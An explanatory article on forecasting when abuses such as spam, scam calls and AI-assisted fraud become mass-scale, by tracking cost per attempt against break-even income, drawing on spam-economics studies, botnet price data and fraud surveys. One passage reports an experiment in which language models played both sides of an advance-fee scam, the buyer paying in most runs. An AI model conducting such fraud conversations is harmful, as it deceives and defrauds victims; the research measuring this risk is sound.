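# Forecasting when a misuse becomes mass-scale from what each attempt costs

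## What is being forecast and how to define it

Forecasting mass-scale misuse means predicting when an abuse of some technology will stop being rare and become part of daily life. Junk email, automated scam calls and phishing kits (ready-made fake login pages sold to criminals) all went through that change. One way to make such a forecast is to track what each attempt costs the abuser and predict a surge once that cost falls below the average income from an attempt. An abuse stays small while attempts lose money, however many people would like to commit it, and grows once they are profitable because the profit attracts more attempts and more criminals.

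Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that fraud has stayed limited because criminals have to pay people to talk to victims, and asking whether language models will do the talking instead. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten off-the-shelf models play a seller who gives away patio furniture but wants a $70 delivery fee in advance, with the same model playing the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. The run cost at most $18, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. The experiment involved no human buyers and left out marketplace accounts, listings and payment accounts, so these figures cover only the cost of the conversation, which used to require paid labor.

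*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also lists the falling cost of convincing deepfakes among the reasons such fraud is growing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the extra harm from AI-assisted cyber-attacks by multiplying four quantities: the number of attacks today, the fractional increase due to AI, the success rate of the added attacks, and the harm from each success. It cautions that attack volume may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are. If so, the number of criminals today would be a poor guide to future attack volume, and forecasters could try using the price of an attempt instead.

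### The terms, in one invented case

Suppose a gang sells concert tickets that do not exist, by chatting with buyers online. (The gang is imaginary, and so are its figures.)

An *attempt* is one try at one target, here one chat with one would-be buyer, however many messages it takes. A forecaster who adds up calls and texts counts many attempts twice, because scams often use both. Gallup's survey report *United States of Scams* (2026) found that half of scams used two or more methods of communication, and that 70% of those with a phone call also had text messages.

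The *price per attempt* is everything the gang pays for one chat: the worker's time, the account, the delivery of messages and a share of fixed costs. In year 1 it is $3.30, of which $3.00 is the worker's time. One chat in a hundred ends in a $200 payment, and the people who move the money through their bank accounts keep half of it. The average chat therefore earns the gang $1.00, which is the *break-even price*, and the gang loses $2.30 on each one. Real abusers have similar costs outside the conversation. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) lists bought or scripted accounts, labour and time, as well as the merchant accounts, bank cards and recruited "money mules" through which abusers turn a fraud into cash. Each extra one of those needs its own investment, with no discount for scale.

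The *cost curve* is the price of one fixed task, done equally well, plotted over time. Here the task is the chat, and software lowers its price from $3.00 in year 1 to $1.50 in year 2 and 60 cents at the start of year 3. The other 30 cents of each attempt's cost doesn't change, so an attempt costs $3.30, then $1.80, then 90 cents, and falls below break-even at the start of year 3. "Equally well" matters because if the cheap software made a sale in only one of every three hundred chats, an average chat would earn 33 cents, and an attempt at 90 cents would still lose money.

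*Take-off* is the date from which volume grows much faster than before, under a rule the forecaster sets in advance. The *lag* is the time between the price crossing break-even and take-off. If take-off comes at the start of year 4, the lag is 12 months, during which gangs hear about the software, get it working and find enough people to move the money. The abuse is *mass-scale* once its volume passes a level the forecaster chooses, say 50 chats a month for every 1,000 adults, whatever its growth rate. Abuse could take off and then flatten out well below that level.

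To *back-test* the method is to try it on past cases using only what people knew at the time. For the ticket gang, a tester could take the prices and counts available at the end of year 2, project when an attempt would cost less than $1.00, add a lag based on earlier cases, and compare the resulting date with what happened. Using the one-in-a-hundred success rate would be cheating if it first came out at the gang's trial in year 6.

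### What to count

Before looking at any price, the forecaster has to decide which number is supposed to surge. Four candidates hang together in one product:

money lost = attempts made × share that reach a person × share of those that succeed × average loss per success

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of attempts that reach a person, and multiplying the first three gives the number of victims, if nobody falls for the scam twice. Suppose the ticket gang goes from 1,000 chats a day to 2,000, while the marketplace's filter goes from stopping half of them to stopping three quarters. Attempts double, but the number that reach a buyer stays at 500. If the share of those that succeed rises from 1% to 2%, victims double from 5 to 10 a day. If the gang also halves its ticket price, the total lost each day returns to its original level.

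Measures of real fraud diverge in the same way. Consumers sent the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, nearly the same as in 2023. The share of those people who reported losing money rose from 27% to 38%, and the total they reported losing rose 25%. Roughly 40% more people therefore reported a loss, but the average loss fell by about a tenth. Jagtiani and colleagues report that in Britain that year, cases of authorised push payment fraud, where a criminal tricks the victim into sending money, fell 20%, but the amount lost fell only 2%.

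Total losses also depend heavily on a few victims. In the Gallup survey, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. An FTC official attributed part of the 2025 rise in reported losses to a sharp increase in people losing $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

The price argument is about attempts made, so a strict test would count those. Hardly anyone outside the gangs and the filter operators can see that number. Attempts that reach a person are the next best measure, and they are also what the public notices. The forecaster should count them per person per month, because the share of people who receive them cannot exceed 100%. Gallup found that 41% of US adults face a scam attempt every day, so that share could double at most once. A second series on victims would also be useful, since better AI may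 raise the success rate without changing the number of attempts.

### Where the numbers come from

Filter statistics are the closest thing to a count of attempts, but they include only the attempts a filter caught, so they rise when the filter improves. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Italy, where phone operators have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day that come from abroad but display Italian numbers. The series starts on 19 November 2025, when the blocking began, so it can't be used to estimate how many such calls were made before that date.

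Complaint counts omit victims who don't report. The FTC says its database, the Consumer Sentinel Network, holds unverified reports and is not a survey. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2026), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, cites a Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims tell law enforcement, and a study in which about 5% of people hit by mass-market fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government agency. Gallup found that 13% of victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement. A poll reported in 2026 by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that 15% reported to federal law enforcement and 58% to their bank or card company. The agencies also disagree on what a scam is. The FBI's complaint form has no box for scams, so analysts have to work out the type of crime from what the victim wrote.

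Under-reporting need not distort the estimated date of a take-off. If one victim in twenty complains every year, complaints double in the same month as victims do. Reported totals will still be too low, however. Older Americans reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates the true figure at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

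Changes in how reports are collected distort the date. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) mentions 70 new data sources for 2025, and *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) lists 44 sources for road-toll scams alone by that autumn. The FTC told Congress that fraud reports rose from 2.6 million to 3 million that year, but some of the rise may come only from the added sources. In November 2024 the FTC stopped taking credit-bureau complaints from two contributors, which lowers the total number of reports but should not affect the fraud count, because credit-bureau problems are a separate category.

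People can also stop complaining while the misuse continues. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls were about 48% lower in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2021, yet the robocall tally that Altwlkany and colleagues quote reached its highest monthly average since 2019. The FTC also deletes reports older than five years, so anyone who wants to back-test a forecast later needs to save the raw data now.

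Decoy phone lines and inboxes, which researchers call honeypots, collect data without relying on complaints. They belong to nobody, so nearly everything they receive is unwanted. Altwlkany and colleagues ran more than 100,000 decoy numbers in 65 countries and kept 8.7 million call records. But how a decoy responds affects what it receives. Calls kept coming when the lines silently rejected them, but far fewer followed when the lines answered and played a notice about recording. Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Calling?*, ran up to 66,606 lines for 11 months and found no evidence that answering brings more calls later. The two findings are compatible, since a recording notice gives scammers a good reason to stop calling a number. However, a time series that mixed periods of rejecting calls with periods of playing the notice would show a fall that the researchers had caused.

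Staffing also affects the data. The 2025–26 decoys were off for eleven weeks in summer because nobody could watch them, and for ten days in late November, when the team expected more calls. They ran from June to February, which is too short for a comparison with a year earlier. One remedy is to check several sources against each other, as *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) does with decoy lines from industry and universities and other independent data.

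Victim surveys count people who never file a complaint, but their results depend on how the question is worded. Gallup asked 5,173 adults about being "deceived into losing money" and found a rate of 6% for 2025. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) draws on a different survey, in which 33% reported experiencing a scam in the prior year. Despite the higher rate, that survey found smaller losses, at least $42.7 billion compared with Gallup's $68 billion, though it excludes refunded money and Gallup does not. A forecaster can use either definition but has to use the same one throughout.

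Surveys also measure some things much better than others. Gallup's 95% interval for money lost runs from $33 billion to $114 billion, so a real doubling could go undetected. But the margin of error on the full sample is 1.6 points, so a rise from 6% to 12% would be easy to detect.

Security firms, phone apps and trade associations also compile indices from their own customers or members. These come out often and cover abuses that no agency tracks, but they come from companies with something to sell, and outsiders can seldom check the method. One app maker reports that 6.8 of every 10 calls from outside the contact list in Brazil are spam, but this figure covers only people who installed the app, perhaps because they were already getting many spam calls. The ceiling problem also affects a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, which found attempted or actual payment fraud at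 79% of organisations in 2024, a share that cannot double.

### Dating take-off

A usable rule is that take-off is the first quarter in which volume is at least twice that of the same quarter a year earlier, provided that it stays at or above that doubled level for the next four quarters. Comparing like quarters removes the seasons. Here is an invented series for the ticket gang and its imitators, in chats reaching a buyer per 1,000 adults per month:

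| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 11 | 12 | 24 | 13 |
| Year 3 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Year 4 | 30 | 38 | 47 | 58 |
| Year 5 | 70 | 82 | 95 | 105 |

The 24 in year 2 is more than twice the 11 of a year before, but the figure drops to 13 the next quarter. A temporary event, such as a famous band's tour, could cause a spike like this. Jagtiani and colleagues cite industry reports that stock-themed phishing ran 150–200% above its usual level during the GameStop share frenzy of January 2021. The first quarter to meet the whole rule is Q1 of year 4, when 30 is more than twice 14 and the next four figures all stay above 28.

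Other rules give other dates, and with them other lags. The price, remember, crossed break-even at the start of year 3.

| Rule | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles within 12 months and stays there for a year | Year 4, Q1 | 12 months |
| Doubles within 12 months | Year 2, Q3 | minus 6 months |
| Passes 50 per 1,000 adults per month | Year 4, Q4 | 21 months |
| Triples within 12 months and stays there for a year | never | none |

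Without the staying condition, the surge seems to come half a year before the price fell far enough, so the forecaster would reject a method that had worked. The tripling rule misses a tenfold rise because the rise was steady. Anyone who chose the rule afterwards could get almost any lag they liked. The drawback of the recommended rule is that nobody can confirm the take-off of year 4 until the data for the first quarter of year 5 are in.

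The definition needs one more condition for small counts, because a rise from two cases to five means little. *Will It Ever Fly?*, a 1997 marketing study of new household durables, handled the same problem in sales data with a sliding threshold that requires a larger percentage rise when the base is small. This threshold correctly identified the take-off in over 90% of product categories. A cruder rule for abuse data is to ignore any doubling from a base of fewer than 100 recorded cases. If cases occur independently, chance seldom moves a count of 100 by more than about 20.

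Data on legal products in that study also give the price argument some support. Across 16 post-war product categories, the price at take-off averaged 63% of the launch price, and a model using price and market penetration predicted take-off a year ahead with an average error of 1.2 years. But the study acknowledges that causation may run both ways, since rising sales can push prices down. A growing number of scammers can likewise push down the price of scam software.

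### A model forecast question

A forecast question should name the abuse, the country, the data series, the threshold and the deadline. A forecast that "AI scams will explode" is too vague to be proved wrong. For AI-assisted fraud, the baseline could be the FBI's count of more than 22,000 complaints in 2025, according to Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?*. Doubling that, with room for rounding, gives a threshold of 46,000. Because the data are yearly, the count must reach that threshold for 2026 and still meet it for 2027.

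The weak spot is the label. Victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved, as Gallup notes, and a gang that replaces a worker with a model produces more AI-assisted fraud without producing more fraud. A companion question on all scams, such as whether Gallup's 6% reaches 12%, would guard against that if Gallup repeats the survey. The main question then reads:

> Will the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center count at least 46,000 complaints about AI-assisted fraud for each of 2026 and 2027, in annual reports it publishes by 31 December 2028? The first figure published for each year settles the question. If the FBI drops or redefines the category, the question is void.

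## Calculating the break-even price of an attempt

An attempt is worth making when its expected income is higher than its price:

conversion rate × income kept per success > price per attempt

The left-hand side is the break-even price, which for the ticket gang is 1% × $100 = $1.00. The conversion rate has to count every attempt, including failures, because the gang pays for those too. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley writes in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) that the cost must also include finding suitable victims and turning stolen access into money.

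### Fixed costs, cash-out and punishment

Some costs arise only once, however many attempts follow. Suppose that 10 of the 30 cents the gang pays outside the conversation come from spreading a $3,000 set-up cost over 30,000 chats. A rival that can manage only 3,000 chats pays $1.00 per chat for the same set-up. With software at 60 cents and other costs at 20 cents, the rival's price per attempt is $1.80, so it loses money while the larger gang makes a profit. Fixed costs also give abusers a reason to continue when income falls. Once the gang has spent the $3,000, each further chat costs it only 80 cents, so it will continue if income drops to 85 cents per chat, although no newcomer would start at that level.

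The gang keeps $100 from each $200 sale only if every payment goes through. If banks reverse one payment in five, the gang keeps an average of $80 per sale, and its break-even price falls to 80 cents. An attempt at the start of year 3, which costs 90 cents, would then lose money.

Cash-out can also limit the number of successes. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers, so password thieves need money mules who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. Each mule can handle one or two transfers before payments start to bounce. So the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain reports that stolen bank credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

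Punishment enters the sum as a probability multiplied by a cost. If one chat in 100,000 leads to an arrest, and the gang would pay $10,000 to avoid one, the risk takes another 10 cents off the value of each chat. The full condition is:

(conversion rate × amount taken × share kept) − (chance of punishment × cost of punishment) > cost of one more attempt + (fixed costs ÷ number of attempts)

For the gang, the left-hand side is now (1% × $200 × 40%) − (0.001% × $10,000), or 70 cents, while the right-hand side is still 90 cents. The gang would break even only if the software cost fell from 60 cents per chat to 40 cents.

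### A worked case: pharmacy spam

For most real abuses, the conversion rate is the hardest of these numbers to find. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured it from inside the Storm botnet, a criminal network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's master servers sent jobs through "proxy" machines to "worker" machines, which sent the emails. The researchers ran eight proxies and altered the jobs that passed through them, so that links in the emails led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy site. The copy took no payment details, so they counted anyone who reached the purchase page as a buyer. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, so the study did not add to anyone's spam.

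Over 26 days, the altered jobs covered about 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Roughly 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, for a total of $2,731.88. That is one attempted order per 12.4 million emails, or $7.86 in attempted orders per million emails.

The spammer would have kept only part of that, because online pharmacies of this kind paid a commission of about 40–50% to whoever brought in the customer. That leaves at most $3.93 per million emails. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) gave a market price of $20 to $50 for sending a million emails, and Kanich and colleagues cited an earlier estimate of just under $80. A spammer who hired a service at $20 per million would have spent about $6,950 on this campaign to earn less than $1,400.

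Twenty-eight orders is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The 95% interval runs from about 19 to 40 orders, and even 40 orders would bring in only $11 per million emails. The true income would be lower if some of the 28 customers gave up before paying, and higher if some ordered again.

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues think its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so never paid the market price. The pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of email domains as the emails Storm used to infect new machines, which only its operators could have sent. Addresses that Storm copied from victims' hard drives also later appeared on the pharmacy mailing lists. None of the smaller campaigns on the botnet showed either pattern.

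If so, the operators' main cost was the labour of writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guess took two or three good programmers. The study saw only about 1.5% of Storm's activity. Scaled up to the whole botnet and a full year of continuous sending, the orders come to about $3.5 million from about 445 billion emails. Assuming a round $100,000 for each of three programmers, sending cost about 70 cents per million emails, which left the operators a healthy profit on their commission of $3.93 per million.

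The market price of $20 per million emails is the operators' real cost only if they could have rented out their machines at that price instead, which would have required enough willing customers. Kanich and colleagues suspect that the rental market was too small and inefficient to produce competitive prices. A few customers could perhaps have afforded $20. ClickZ's *Spam Economics* describes a campaign in which Howard Carmack, known as the Buffalo Spammer, sent 10 million emails for a herbal stimulant and received $10 for each of 36 sales. He therefore earned $36 per million emails, enough to cover a price of $20 but not $50.

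A market price includes the seller's profit and applies to outsiders who have to hire the service. It is the right price for predicting when people with no equipment can join in. For abusers with their own equipment it is usually too high, so a forecast based on it will predict that they start later than they do. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Economics of Spam* (2008) that one sale in ten million emails is acceptable when sending is almost free. At Storm's average order and a 50% commission, that rate earns $4.88 per million emails, which would have been enough for Storm's operators but would have meant heavy losses for anyone renting from them.

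### When someone has to answer the replies

Pharmacy spam needs almost no labour per recipient. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) analyses a more labour-intensive scam, in which a stranger emails about a hidden fortune and eventually asks the victim for money. The first email costs next to nothing, but everyone who replies needs a long correspondence and sometimes phone calls. The costly attempt is therefore the conversation, which the scammer pays for whether or not the other person ever sends money.

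Herley calls a target "viable" if attacking that person yields a profit. Attacking everyone pays if:

share of viable targets > cost of an attempt ÷ (net gain from a viable target + cost of an attempt)

This is the basic break-even condition, with the share of viable targets as the conversion rate. If 1% of people are viable targets, the net gain from each viable target must exceed 99 times the cost of an attempt. The model leaves out punishment because Herley treats the risk of arrest for internet crime as negligible.

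Of the scam emails in one online catalogue, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although many people already associate Nigeria with fraud. Herley uses this arithmetic to argue that the far-fetched story saves the scammer money by putting off people who would reply, take up time and then back out. The invented figures below show how this could work. Each row starts with a million emails, and each victim pays $2,000.

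| First email | Replies | Victims | Income | Profit if a conversation costs $20 | Profit if it costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 8 | $16,000 | −$4,000 | $15,900 |
| Far-fetched | 100 | 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $9,990 |

At $20 per conversation, the plausible email finds more victims but loses money. It becomes the better choice once a conversation costs less than $6.67. A scammer who then switches to it goes from 100 conversations to 1,000, while the conversion rate drops from 5% to 0.8%. A forecaster who assumed the conversion rate would stay at 5% would therefore expect 50 victims instead of 8.

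Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates. Most of the Nigerian emails may come from beginners who copy a cheap, familiar format and rarely succeed. If so, Herley's explanation of the wording is wrong, but the cost of answering people who never pay still limits the scam.

Scammers may also choose targets by visible signs such as address or occupation. Herley models an attacker who ranks everyone by how promising they look. The ranking places a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, and the net gain from a viable target is nine times the cost of an attempt. If 10% of the population is viable, the attacker profits most by attacking 24.6% of the population, and the victims make up 8.18% of the population. If only 1% is viable, those figures fall to 1.63% and 0.34%. A tenfold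 drop in the share of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold, because attacks further down the ranking would lose money overall.

When an attempt costs less, attacking more people becomes profitable. Suppose that 1% of people are viable and the cost of an attempt falls by 90%, while the income from each victim stays the same. On Herley's curve, the attacker should then attack about 18.8% of the population, which would make victims of 0.82% of the population. Attempts rise more than elevenfold but victims only 2.4-fold, because the attacker was already targeting the most promising people. In this model, a single attacker can produce a surge in attempts without any new attackers joining.

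A low price per attempt also protects small gangs from bad luck. In one of Herley's examples, an attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. A gang with $10,000 can make 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance that all of them fail, even if the scheme is profitable on average. At $2 per attempt, the same budget buys 5,000 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is below 1%. Gangs with little money may therefore have to wait until the price is well below break-even.

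In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) compared attackers who put effort into each target with those who send the same thing to everyone. Assuming that a campaign like Storm's just broke even, 350 million emails cost $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each target, valued at the minimum wage, can reach 386 people for that money. To match the campaign's income, this attacker must earn about 900,000 times as much from each person approached. The attacker can do this only by finding people who are unusually rich or unusually easy to deceive, and by recognising them in advance.

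Personalising a mass email could raise its success rate. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and targeted ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. If spam that earns $8 per million emails improved by the same factor, it would earn $36, so personalisation would break even at $28 per million emails, which is too little to pay a person to do it. The AI conversations in Squire's experiment cost about 1.5 cents each, or $15,000 per million. That is more than 500 times the break-even price for contacting everyone on the mailing list, but using AI to answer only those who reply would be far cheaper than paying a person to do so.

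### Why many workable attacks never pay

Most people ignore most security advice, and most of them come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) explains this by pointing out that an attack can succeed against some people without being profitable on average. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If the three are independent, a thief gets into one account for every million people attacked. With $100 in the account, the attack is worth at most a hundredth of a cent per person. If 100 thieves try the same attack, they all get into the same accounts, and each thief's average share falls to $1 per million people attacked.

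A thief could easily steal from a customer who has $100 and uses a dog's name as a password, but cannot identify that customer without searching through everyone else. Careless people are therefore safe as long as they are rare or are careless in different ways. A forecaster can infer little about whether a new attack will spread from a demonstration that it works on a few people. The percentages are illustrative, but fairly large changes to them would not alter this conclusion.

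Even a profitable attack may stay rare if criminals can earn more from other crimes. Florêncio and Herley mention a technique that tricked European card terminals into accepting a wrong PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it, because the terminals also accepted American cards, which had no PIN protection. An attack can therefore surge only if an attempt is more profitable than the crimes the same people already commit.

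This applies to abusers who want money and do not care whom they get it from. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers driven by revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, who may be willing to continue at a loss.

### From one abuser to total volume

The calculation so far gives the break-even price for one abuser. Other abusers' break-even prices will differ because they live in countries with different wages, know different mules or are better at persuading people. Florêncio and Herley use such differences in costs to explain why several kinds of attack on the same accounts coexist. The total volume at any price depends on how many abusers have a break-even price above it.

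In this example, ten gangs each hold 1,000 chats a month whenever an attempt costs less than the gang's break-even price, and none otherwise. The cost of an attempt falls by 10 cents a year. In the "spread" case, the gangs' break-even prices run from 95 cents down to 5 cents in 10-cent steps. In the "bunched" case, six gangs break even at 55 cents, and the other four at 95, 85, 75 and 5 cents respectively.

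| Year | Price per attempt | Chats per month, spread | Chats per month, bunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 cents | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 60 cents | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 50 cents | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 40 cents | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 30 cents | 7,000 | 9,000 |

Volume triples in year 3 if the thresholds are bunched, but if they are spread out it grows by at most a third in any year and never meets the doubling rule for take-off. Price data could help most in the bunched case, because volume is flat in year 2 and a forecaster who extended the trend would predict 3,000 chats again in year 3.

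Bunching is likely when many abusers buy the same tool, pay the same market price for it and go after the same kind of victim. Storm's case suggests a different pattern, in which a few groups with their own equipment start early and a larger number of renters follow once the market price falls far enough.

A sudden drop in price can also cause a surge. If the price in the table fell from 70 cents to 30 cents within one year, even the spread-out gangs would go from 3,000 chats to 7,000. Each year's growth depends on how many thresholds the price passes, so a forecaster needs to know how fast the price is falling and roughly where the thresholds lie.

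Newcomers also change the thresholds. The six gangs that start in year 3 of the bunched case all need money mules. Suppose the added demand raises the mules' cut from 50% to 60% of each payment. The gangs then keep a fifth less, and a break-even price of 55 cents drops to 44 cents. At 50 cents per attempt they lose money again, and some will have to leave until the mules' cut comes down or the price falls further. Herley's 2010 paper describes a similar effect in the goods criminals sell. Each stolen credential or hijacked computer becomes less valuable when automated attacks produce large numbers of them. Simply counting thresholds therefore tends to overstate how far volume will rise.

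### What a forecaster knows and what has to be guessed

Prices of criminal services are usually the easiest inputs to find, because sellers advertise them. Kanich and colleagues found offers of spam delivery to US addresses at $70 to more than $100 per million, with large discounts for volume. Commissions and the prices of advertised goods are also fairly easy to find. The costs of groups that do everything themselves and the share of payments that banks stop are much harder to find, and estimates of the risk of punishment are mostly guesswork.

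Conversion rates are often guesses too. In an early article on spam, The Register reported one estimate that fewer than 50 people in a million respond to bulk email, and another that phishers need only one response in a million. Carmack's campaign made 3.6 sales per million emails, about 45 times Storm's rate of 0.08. A footnote in *Spamalytics* gives Carmack's conversion rate as 0.00036, but the correct figure is 0.00036 *percent*. Using the footnote's figure would turn 36 sales into 3,600. *Spamalytics* also warns against applying Storm's rates to other campaigns, and CCIED's web page for the project repeats the warning.

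The prices abusers pay give a rough check on their conversion rates. Someone who hires a spam service at $20 per million emails and keeps half of each $97.57 order needs 0.41 sales per million emails to break even, five times Storm's rate. If such customers keep hiring the service, their conversion rate is probably at least that high. A one-time purchase is weaker evidence, because the buyer may lose money on it.

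Abusers also have to guess, because criminals rarely share their results and can learn the odds only by trial and error. Herley gives the example of an attacker who overestimates the share of viable targets tenfold and the gain fivefold, and thinks the ranking of targets is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate. The attacker's return is nearly 6,900 times lower than expected. The number of attempts can therefore rise for a while because abusers overestimate the return, or stay low after an abuse has become profitable because nobody has noticed.

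If punishment is negligible, the break-even price is proportional to the conversion rate, so a tenfold error in the conversion rate causes a tenfold error in the price. With ten times as many orders, Storm's emails would have earned a commission of about $39 per million, and a spammer could have profited from hiring a service at $20 per million. With a tenth as many orders, they would have earned about 39 cents per million, less than even the operators' estimated cost of 70 cents.

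The faster the price of an attempt is falling, the less an error in the break-even price moves the forecast date. If the price halves every year, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years. If it falls by 20% a year, the same error moves the date by more than ten years. A cost floor can make the forecast even further off, because the price may never fall to break-even. If the ticket gang sold to one buyer in ten instead of one in a hundred, the average chat would earn $10 and the scam would have been profitable from year 1, when an attempt cost $3.30. At one in a thousand, a chat would earn 10 cents, less than the 30 cents the gang pays for everything except the conversation, so the scam would never be profitable even if the software were free.

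## Test case: email spam

Junk email was a minor nuisance for most of the 1990s, but by 2003 it made up more than half of the world's email. The price method may have trouble explaining this growth, because sending email may have been cheap enough for spammers from the start. If so, a falling price can't explain why spam surged when it did.

### How much spam people received

Figures for the 1990s are scarce. In the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the US Congress put spam at over half of all email, up from an estimated 7% in 2001. Pew Research Center (2003) reported a "huge increase" in spam in recent years, and some of the users it surveyed were using email less because of it.

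Most later figures for spam's share of email come from companies that sell filters. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) uses an estimate of 56% for late 2003, and *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) uses one of 65% for June 2004. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues) cites Symantec's figure of 89% for 2010. The security company Kaspersky put the share at about 47% in 2024. These companies see different customers' email, so small differences between their figures mean little.

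| Date | Spam as a share of email | Spam emails per legitimate email |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 0.08 |
| November 2003 | 56% | 1.3 |
| June 2004 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 2010 | 89% | 8.1 |
| 2024 | 47% | 0.9 |

The last column shows growth better, because spam's share of email cannot exceed 100%. Between 2004 and 2010 that share rose by just over a third, while spam per legitimate email more than quadrupled.

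Congress's two figures imply that spam per legitimate email rose at least 13-fold in two years, so it more than tripled in at least one of those years. By late 2003 growth was slowing. Liu's figures give about 62 spam emails per user per day in November 2003, and Laurie and Clayton's give about 80 seven months later, or growth of roughly 60% a year. The year-on-year doubling that defines take-off therefore came earlier, most likely in 2002. Spam must also have doubled in the 1990s to reach even 7%, but without quarterly counts from those years a forecaster can't tell whether the rule would pick an earlier date.

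### What it cost to send

The price data are worse than the volume data. Laurie and Clayton take their prices from a 2004 survey by Goodman and Rounthwaite, in *Stopping Outgoing Spam*, which found that spammers charged between $10 and $300 per million emails. Spammers had charged as much as $1,000 per million at an unstated earlier date. The well-known spammer Scott Richter reportedly sent 50 to 250 million emails a day in 2004 at $200 per million, which would bring in $10,000 to $50,000 a day.

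The evidence for 2010 is much better. Stone-Gross and colleagues obtained 16 servers belonging to the operators of Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. They also had a copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum where spammers bought and sold services. Small customers there paid $100 to $500 per million emails. Large customers could rent a botnet able to send 100 million emails a day for $10,000 a month, or about $3.30 per million at full capacity.

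Rao and Reiley give the capacity as 10 million emails a day, which would make the price about $33 per million. The lower price of $3.30 fits the Cutwail records better. The servers logged 517 billion emails that recipients' mail systems accepted, which would come to $1.7 million at that price, the bottom of the range that Stone-Gross and colleagues estimate for the gang's profit. A renter with the Storm botnet's sales would have lost heavily at $20 per million, but at $3.30 would have made a small profit before paying for addresses.

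Few renters got the full capacity. One Cutwail client averaged 2,571 emails a day per machine and another averaged 341,980, partly because the first used poor address lists and left most of its machines idle. The prices they actually paid per attempt must have differed enormously.

Cutwail's operators paid far less per email than their customers did. About 121,000 of its infected machines came online each day, and new ones cost $13 per thousand in Asia and $125 per thousand in the United States. Some botnet owners complained of losing half their machines in a day. If Cutwail had replaced half its machines every day, it would have spent between $800 and $7,600 daily to attempt roughly 10 billion emails, or 7 to 70 cents per million.

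Prices for small customers were no lower in 2010 than in 2004, although the ratio of spam to legitimate email had quadrupled. Costs did fall for a few large operators and, probably, for the customers who rented from them in bulk. Prices after 2010 are even harder to find. The closest evidence is a statement by Google (2015) that it had made bulk-registered Google accounts, which spammers use, 30–40% more expensive on the black market.

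### Was email cheap enough from the start?

To work out when spam broke even, a forecaster needs to know how much a million emails earned. Laurie and Clayton collected the few response rates that newspapers had published. Two campaigns reported in 2002 made 130 and 23 sales per million emails. One in 2003, for playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials, made 127, about four times the rate for products such as printer ink. Laurie and Clayton took 30 sales per million as typical.

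At that rate, an advertiser who made $50 on each mortgage enquiry could pay up to $1,500 per million emails. Someone selling fake medicine for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make could pay about $1,700. Both figures are above the highest recorded price, so spam was profitable for both even at that price.

A 1996 modem carried 28,800 bits a second, enough for about 2.3 million short emails a month if it ran day and night. If the internet account and telephone line cost $50 a month, sending cost roughly $21 per million emails. But providers closed spammers' accounts. A spammer who lost a $20 account after one day would have sent about 78,000 emails from it, at a cost of nearly $260 per million, still well below $1,500.

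Sending spam was therefore probably profitable by 1996 for anyone selling high-margin goods, at least six years before spam took off. The lag may have been ten years, since the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor were already proposing in 1992 to curb junk email by making senders do a small computation for each message.

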